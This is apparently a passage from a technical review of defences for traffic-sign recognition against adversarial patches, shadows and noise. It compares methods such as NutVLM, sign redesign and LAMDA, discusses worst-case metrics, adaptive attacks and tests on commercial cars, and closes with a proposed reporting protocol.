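A VLM can also have a defence of its own. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, try to cover both patches and faint noise by first working out which of them is present. Their detector builds on NutNet, the patch locator that covered almost all genuine signs in the DiffSign tests. It adds a measure of how concentrated the reconstruction errors are. If $\ell_b$ is the error in block $b$ of the image, $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of all blocks and $\mathcal{S}$ is the connected region of large errors with the highest total, the concentration of the errors is

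$$C = \frac{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{S}} \ell_b}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \ell_b}.$$

A patch produces large errors in one place, so $C$ is high, while noise spreads the errors over the whole image. The system covers a likely patch in grey. If the errors look more like noise, it leaves the image unchanged and adds a few computed words to the question, meant to direct the VLM back to the relevant parts of the scene.

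The defence raised the average score on questions about traffic signs with patches from 52.48 to 56.31, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, another language model. Even the strongest attack had lowered the undefended score by less than 5 points, from 55.57 to 50.86, so there was little damage to repair. Under the weakest attack, the defended model scored 58.82, higher than the undefended model scored with no attack. Either the defence does something besides undoing the patch, or the grading is too noisy for differences of this size.

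Under noise, the average gain was only about one point, and scores on some tasks fell. With the strongest noise, the score for questions about traffic lights fell from 59.03 to 54.77. Peng and colleagues report that adding words works slightly better against noise than covering parts of the image, with average scores of 44.99 and 44.80. But the 44.99 average includes a score of 46.83 that is given as 45.71 elsewhere in the paper. With the lower score, the average is 44.77, which is below the average for covering, so the evidence for treating noise differently is very weak.

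The detector identified the correct type of image for 71.9% of the driving-scene images, so more than a quarter could trigger the wrong response. The whole system processed 0.44 images per second, and the VLM took up almost all of the processing time. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 30 metres while the system processes one image. The tests included no shadows or light spots, and neither response seems well suited to them.

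### Changing the signs instead of the network

Some signs are hard to tell apart because their designers had human drivers in mind. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, therefore treat the design of the signs as something that training can adjust. They extend the objective of adversarial training so that it searches for a set of sign designs $D$ as well as a network $F$:

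$$\min_{D,\,F} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \ell\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image of a sign built to design $D$, and $y$ is its class. Only the symbol and its colour can change. The outer shape and red border stay fixed because drivers use them to recognise whether a sign is a warning or a prohibition.

The team collected five alternative symbols for each of seven classes, such as different drawings of a bicycle. Working on one class at a time, they trained networks with each alternative and kept the symbol that gave the highest robust accuracy.

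Colours can change gradually, so the team adjusted them with gradients. In each step, they trained the network briefly, attacked the images of one class, calculated how the colour of its symbol affected the loss, and shifted the colour slightly to reduce the loss. They repeated this 600 times for noise and 400 times for patches. All the images were synthetic, made by inserting the symbols into 14 photographs of Austrian signs and varying the blur, lighting and noise.

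The table compares accuracy, in per cent, after adversarial training on the original and the redesigned signs. The noise could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, and the patches were four squares that together covered about 5% of the image. The attacker had full access to the networks.

| Attack and network | Original: clean | Original: attacked | Redesigned: clean | Redesigned: attacked |
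|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ResNet-18 | 87.8 | 49.3 | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| Noise, MobileNet | 77.3 | 28.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| Noise, VGG | 88.0 | 48.6 | 93.3 | 73.9 |
| Patches, ResNet-18 | 95.8 | 67.5 | 97.1 | 83.9 |
| Patches, MobileNet | 92.5 | 45.3 | 95.6 | 69.9 |

With redesigned signs, ResNet-18 gained 25.18 points under noise and 16.33 under patches. The paper's headline figure is "up to 25.18%", but MobileNet gained 32.5 points under noise. Clean accuracy rose in every case, which fits Yang and colleagues' argument that classes have to be far enough apart for a network to be both accurate and robust. A redesign can increase the distances between signs, while adversarial training has to work with the existing ones.

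Most of the benefit came from colour. Symbols in seven different strong colours are much easier to distinguish than seven black ones. But giving each class its own strong colour worked less well than using the computed colours, or even than changing only the symbols.

Bright colours might also help against shadows, which darken a sign but change its colours only slightly, though they might help less against light spots, which wash colours out. Shua and colleagues tested neither attack, and paint also fades over the years.

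The redesign doesn't provide one defence against both attacks. Shua and colleagues computed one set of signs and one network for noise, and a different set and network for patches. A road authority can put up only one of the two designs, and the team leaves a common design for later work.

People could still read the new signs. In an online study with 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% for the original signs, 93% for signs designed to resist patches and 90% for signs designed to resist noise. However, the participants saw a key to the signs beforehand, which drivers passing an unfamiliar sign wouldn't have. Shua and colleagues add that colour-blind people may need designs with further restrictions.

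They say the method isn't ready for use. Seven classes are a small part of the 43 in GTSRB, and a full set has many more similar pairs to separate. Speed limits may be the hardest case, because the method can only redraw or recolour a "50", and there is little room to redraw it.

Replacing the signs already on the roads would also take years and a change in the law, and in the meantime cars would have to recognise both versions of every sign. A network trained on both would have more variation to learn within each class, which could reduce the gain. Attackers could still target the old signs until all of them were replaced.

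## How should defences be compared across attacks and backbones?

LAMDA was the only method in its comparison that raised accuracy under all three attacks on every backbone, but it isn't the best defence by every measure. A filter that lowers accuracy under two of the attacks can still rank higher if a developer cares most about the network's lowest accuracy under any attack. The ranking can also change with how much the attacker knows, which backbone is used and how realistic the test is.

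### Average, worst attack and worst case per image

The simplest summary is a model's average accuracy over several attacks. This makes sense if each attack is equally common, whatever the defence. But a deliberate attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the model's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, its worst-attack accuracy, is more relevant. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for some of MohajerAnsari and colleagues' GTSRB results.

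| Network and defence | Light | Shadow | RP2 | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 75.8 | 61.4 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-18, JPEG compression | 71.1 | 49.6 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-18, LAMDA | 79.4 | 73.9 | 54.8 | 69.4 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/16, none | 71.1 | 68.1 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 58.9 |
| ViT-B/16, bit-depth reduction | 66.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| ViT-B/16, median filtering | 68.7 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 62.3 |
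| ViT-B/16, histogram equalisation | 76.4 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 58.8 |
| ViT-B/16, LAMDA | 75.4 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 70.9 | 60.8 |

JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy under RP2 stickers more than any other method did, but it made shadows the worst attack. Worst-attack accuracy fell slightly, from 50.43% to 49.59%, so an attacker could cancel the whole gain by switching from stickers to shadows.

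On ViT-B/16, bit-depth reduction lowered accuracy under light and shadows but raised worst-attack accuracy from 58.91% to 65.24%, compared with 60.80% for LAMDA, because it helped most where the network was weakest. Median filtering also beat LAMDA on worst-attack accuracy, although it slightly lowered average accuracy. LAMDA ranks first by average accuracy, and histogram equalisation ranks second.

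LAMDA has the highest worst-attack accuracy in six of the eight combinations of backbone and dataset. Bit-depth reduction has the highest in the other two, which are the two transformers on German signs. On LISA, however, bit-depth reduction lowered ViT-B/16's worst-attack accuracy from 43.3% to 37.6%, so its gain on that backbone reversed between datasets, as other gains did.

These calculations are subject to the same doubts as the tables. They show how the choice of measure can change the ranking, but they are weak evidence about which of these defences is better.

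Worst-attack accuracy also depends on which attacks are tested and how strong they are. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, and darkening a shadow can turn a harmless attack into the worst one. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same attacks at the same strength and with the same search effort.

The measure assumes that the attacker picks one method and uses it on every sign. A more careful attacker would choose the best method for each sign, and per-image worst-case accuracy accounts for this. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $k$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ images, the two measures are

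$$A_{\text{attack}} = \min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ik}, \qquad A_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_k c_{ik}.$$

Suppose two networks each misread four of ten signs under shadows and four under stickers, so both have a worst-attack accuracy of 60%. If one network misreads the same four signs under both attacks and the other misreads a different four under each, their per-image worst-case accuracies are 60% and 20%, because the second network misreads eight signs under at least one attack.

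Accuracies alone can't distinguish these networks. For $n$ attacks with accuracies $A_1, \dots, A_n$, they give only a range:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} A_k - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; A_{\text{image}} \;\le\; \min_k A_k.$$

For ViT-B/16, the range is 0% to 65.2% with bit-depth reduction and 12.6% to 60.8% with LAMDA. If errors under the three attacks were independent, LAMDA would reach 35.0% and bit-depth reduction 29.5%, so LAMDA would rank higher even though its upper limit is lower. Both values are likely to be higher in practice, because a blurred sign is hard to read under any attack and the errors therefore probably overlap more than independence implies.

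A researcher can calculate the measure only with the result for each image under each attack, and every attack must start from the same images. The RP2 images in this comparison may show a different selection of signs. If they do, even the stored predictions wouldn't be enough to calculate it.

### Transferred and adaptive attacks

The results above come from attacks computed against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, not against the defended networks. Accuracy in such a transfer test depends both on how well the defended network resists alterations and on how much it differs from the network the attacker used. A defence can therefore gain accuracy merely by changing the network enough that the old attack no longer works.

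Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, show how much the source network matters. They trained 11 networks on GTSRB and, for each one, looked for the ordinary-looking stickers and sticker positions that did the most harm. They then tested every set of stickers on every network. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of two of the networks over five sign classes.

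| Stickers chosen to fool | ResNet-18 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8.6 | 27.0 |
| InceptionV3 | 54.2 | 21.0 |

ResNet-18 looks more robust than InceptionV3 by 33 percentage points when both are tested with stickers chosen for InceptionV3. When each network is tested with stickers chosen for it, InceptionV3 is more robust by 12 points. A comparison of defences could rank them wrongly in the same way if its attacks were all chosen for one network.

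Defended networks show a similar gap. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues digitally placed patches on photographs of real signs and tested three adversarially trained sign detectors. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector recognised without a patch but missed or misread with a 10-by-10-inch patch.

| Adversarially trained detector | Patch from an undefended detector | Direct, one patch per class | Direct, one patch per sign |
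|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
| YOLOF | 13.5 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
| DINO | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

Transferred patches succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 3% of signs, while a direct attack tailored to each sign succeeded five times as often. Testing only with transferred patches would therefore understate the network's vulnerability. Most of the increase came from tailoring the patch, so a study should state how specific the attack is as well as which network it targets.

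An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search for an effective alteration. With a JPEG filter, the researcher compresses every candidate image before the classifier scores it. If the search uses gradients, it also needs a smooth approximation of JPEG's rounding, because the rounding itself provides no useful gradient. With random resizing or randomised smoothing, the search has to average over many random draws, because an alteration that works for one draw may fail for another.

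Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the general case for testing each defence with attacks designed for it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), as did Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Both teams used such attacks to break most of the published defences they tested, which had looked strong. A fixed set of standard attacks is useful for comparing defences, but it can't replace attacks designed for each one.

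Simple checks can reveal a search that is too weak. Accuracy should fall as the search gets longer or the permitted alteration grows, and it should approach zero once the attacker may change the whole image at will. A direct attack should also do at least as much harm as a transferred one, because an attacker with access to the network can always reuse the transferred pattern.

One result in *REAP* doesn't meet this last condition. Patches computed against the adversarially trained YOLOF fooled the trained Faster R-CNN on 7.0% of signs. Patches of the same kind computed against Faster R-CNN itself fooled it on only 5.1%. So one patch per class can do more damage than the direct search found. Hingun and colleagues see no sign of masked gradients, but say such surprising robustness needs more research before anyone can be fully confident in it.

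### Which differences belong to the backbone?

Researchers developed many sign attacks on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and usually trained each network only on the dataset in its name. That makes it hard to tell whether a sign is easy to attack because of the network or because of the data. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) separated these effects by training eight networks on both datasets: LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN, a sign network with a spatial transformer, and five general-purpose networks. All eight used 32×32-pixel images and the same training settings.

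The team computed alterations for a stop sign and a speed-limit sign against each network. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool and the most confident in the wrong answer. The general-purpose networks were mostly harder to fool or less confident. ResNet-18, for instance, read a slightly altered American stop sign as "speed limit 45" with 31% confidence, compared with 80% for GTSRB-CNN trained on the same data. When the alteration was more visible, ResNet-18's confidence rose to 89%.

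This supports the suspicion that the two standard networks are unusually easy to fool, although two signs per dataset are little evidence. It also casts doubt on transfer tests that use these networks as their source, because a search that stops as soon as it fools one of them may produce weak alterations, which would make every other network look robust.

The team then printed the altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the network output the attacker's chosen class.

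| Network | LISA: slight alteration | LISA: visible alteration | GTSRB: slight alteration | GTSRB: visible alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 39.1 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0 | 61.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| With spatial transformer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The training data mattered about as much as the network. The slight alteration succeeded 100% of the time against LISA-CNN trained on American signs, but 1.7% of the time when it was trained on German ones. The spatial transformer network, the design that did best in Khan and colleagues' comparison, resisted three of the four printed signs but failed completely on the fourth, so it has no general advantage here. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose networks were more robust in physical tests too, but their printed test included none of those networks.

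The sign class can matter just as much. Bayzidi and colleagues put stickers on real signs and filmed them from a moving car, starting 50 metres away. Well-placed ordinary stickers reduced accuracy on a 30 km/h sign to 0.7%, and RP2 stickers to 29.2%. Accuracy on a stop sign stayed at 100% with either kind, probably because of the sign's unique shape. Stop signs are the most common object in physical tests, so these tests may miss the cases where a defence is most needed.

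Differences in pretraining can also look like differences between backbones. Developers often start a large transformer from weights learned on millions of photographs and train a small sign network from scratch. If the transformer then resists shadows better, its pretraining may be the reason. MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't report whether they pretrained their four backbones or what input size they used.

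Input size changes how much a defence smooths the image. If a sign is 30 pixels wide in the camera image and the system enlarges it to 224 pixels, a 3×3 median filter covers less than half an original pixel in each direction. At 32 pixels, the same filter covers almost three. JPEG divides the larger image into 784 blocks and the smaller one into 16. Two studies that both report "median filtering" or "JPEG compression" can therefore test very different amounts of smoothing.

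Tuning matters most for the undefended network, since every gain is measured from it. The ResNet-18 that Pavlitska and colleagues trained misread 0.8% of clean GTSRB signs, while the undefended ResNet-18 in the nine-defence comparison misread 4.0%. Different test images may explain part of the gap. But if the baseline was poorly tuned, some of LAMDA's four-point gain on clean signs only makes up for the poor tuning. In a fair comparison, the undefended network gets as many tuning attempts as the defended one.

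### More realistic patches

Many digital tests paste a patch onto an image without matching the sign's angle or lighting. For *REAP*, Hingun and colleagues annotated 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs so that a patch tilts with the sign and takes on its brightness and contrast. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

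They also ran the same attacks on synthetic signs, using one standard picture per class. The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, before and after adversarial training. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and the large one is two rectangles of 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector and patch | Synthetic: undefended | Synthetic: trained | Realistic: undefended | Realistic: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
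| Faster R-CNN, small | 73.1 | 43.9 | 39.2 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, large | 99.6 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, small | 88.6 | 73.4 | 38.9 | 12.7 |
| YOLOF, large | 100.0 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 64.3 |
| DINO, small | 56.9 | 22.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| DINO, large | 96.4 | 52.7 | 83.5 | 4.3 |

The synthetic test exaggerates the attacks and, with large patches, also understates the benefit of the defence. On Faster R-CNN, adversarial training appears useless against large synthetic patches but lowers attack success by 28 points on realistic images. Brightness seems to explain much of the difference. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised attack success by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

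The DINO figures need some caution. In the main test with 100 sign classes, the trained detector missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to patches seen in training. It may have learned that a patch usually sits on a sign, which would help in this test but could cause false alarms on a wall with a patch on it. The benchmark contains no shadow or light attacks, so it doesn't test whether the same training would help against them.

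Tests with printed patches include the effects of printing and the camera, but they need plain patches as a control. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested computed patches and plain black or white squares on a stop sign in front of a small test vehicle. At 30 cm, the large computed patches lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for the plain squares. At 60 cm, the black square did more harm than any of the computed patches.

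Part of an attack's effect may therefore come from simply covering some of the sign. A defence study that includes plain squares can show whether a defence disrupts the computed pattern or copes with a partly hidden sign. However, D'Urso and colleagues measured changes in confidence, and confidence for the clean sign varied between 0.71 and 0.90 with distance. Most of the effects beyond 45 cm were smaller than that variation.

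### Tests on cars as sold

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They took three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, used each to compute patches against two public detectors, and put the patches on stop and 25 mph signs. The cars drove towards the signs at 5 mph on a sunny car park roof, three times for each of the 30 combinations.

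Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, succeeded every time, and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other research models. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, since the team's versions roughly matched or exceeded the original success rates against the models they were computed for.

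The team also found that three of the four cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute after the team had hidden it, and they cleared it only after passing the sign's position. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $j$. A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, but an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work in only one:

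$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

How much a defence helps therefore depends on the type of attack. Suppose a defence lowers the attack's success in each of five stretches from 60% to 40%. Against a hiding attack, overall success falls from 7.8% to 1.0%. Against a false sign, it falls only from 99.0% to 92.2%, so the same defence barely helps.

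When the attacker had full access to the detector, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% when the sign was 5 to 10 metres away. Under the formula, its overall success rate across a range of speeds and memory times is 6.6%. For another attack, SIB, the same calculation reduces the rate from 87.1% to 45.1%.

The formula treats the stretches as independent, although a sticker that works at one distance often works at the next. If a hiding attack with a 60% success rate in each stretch always succeeded in either all five or none, it would succeed 60% of the time overall. Memory also can't fully explain the results on the road, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled did remember signs.

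Attacks using false signs have succeeded much more often. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma and colleagues tested their DiffSign pictures on cars from two leading brands, with ten drives per scenario. They moved each car away between drives to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" warning in 97% of the drives. The gap between 97% and 6.7% fits the formulas, but the two studies also used different attacks, signs and cars, so it doesn't measure the effect of memory.

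Both results show why a study should keep the frames from each approach to a sign in order and report accuracy by distance. An average over shuffled images can't show whether a car would have read the sign correctly at least once. Neither result shows which defences are better, because makers don't disclose how their systems work.

### A protocol for reporting

The following steps would make studies of sign defences easier to compare.

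1. Start every attack from the same clean images. Include stickers, shadows and light spots, state their strength and the length of the search, and add plain stickers as a control.
2. Choose the settings of each defence on separate validation images. Keep at least one kind of attack out of both training and tuning, and use it only in the final test.
3. Report transferred attacks from more than one source network, then attack each defended network directly with the defence included in the search.
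4. Use at least two convolutional networks and two transformers. State their input size and pretraining, and tune the undefended version of each as carefully as the defended one.
5. Train each version at least five times from different random starting points. Give the spread of results and a confidence interval for each difference.
6. Report clean accuracy for every class, robust accuracy for every attack, worst-attack accuracy and per-image worst-case accuracy.
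7. Measure the time per image and the memory used, on named hardware, with the defence running.
8. Publish the prediction for every image under every attack, along with the attacked images and the code.

The last step also makes the confidence intervals possible. Suppose a defence corrects $b$ errors on a test set of $N$ images and introduces $w$ new ones. An approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is

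$$\frac{b-w}{N} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+w}}{N}.$$

If a defence corrects 30 errors on 744 images and adds 22, accuracy rises by 1.1 points with a margin of error of 1.9 points, so the defence may have no overall effect. Accuracy with and without the defence is not enough to recover these two counts. The margin leaves out variation between training runs, and it is too narrow if the test set contains many pictures of the same physical sign, because errors on these tend to occur together.

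Much of this takes little computing time. Zhong and colleagues' shadow search needed 127 queries per image against GTSRB-CNN, or about 1.6 million for the full GTSRB test set. At the 0.025 milliseconds per image that Pavlitska and colleagues measured for ResNet-18, those queries would take about 40 seconds, excluding the time to draw the shadows. Attacking 200 such networks, enough for ten methods on four backbones with five training runs each, would take a little over two hours. Larger backbones, more robust networks and attacks that need gradients would take longer.

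Printing signs and driving past them costs far more than testing on stored images. A team could run the whole comparison on stored images, then print only the attacks that determine how the defences rank, using a stop sign and at least one speed limit sign.
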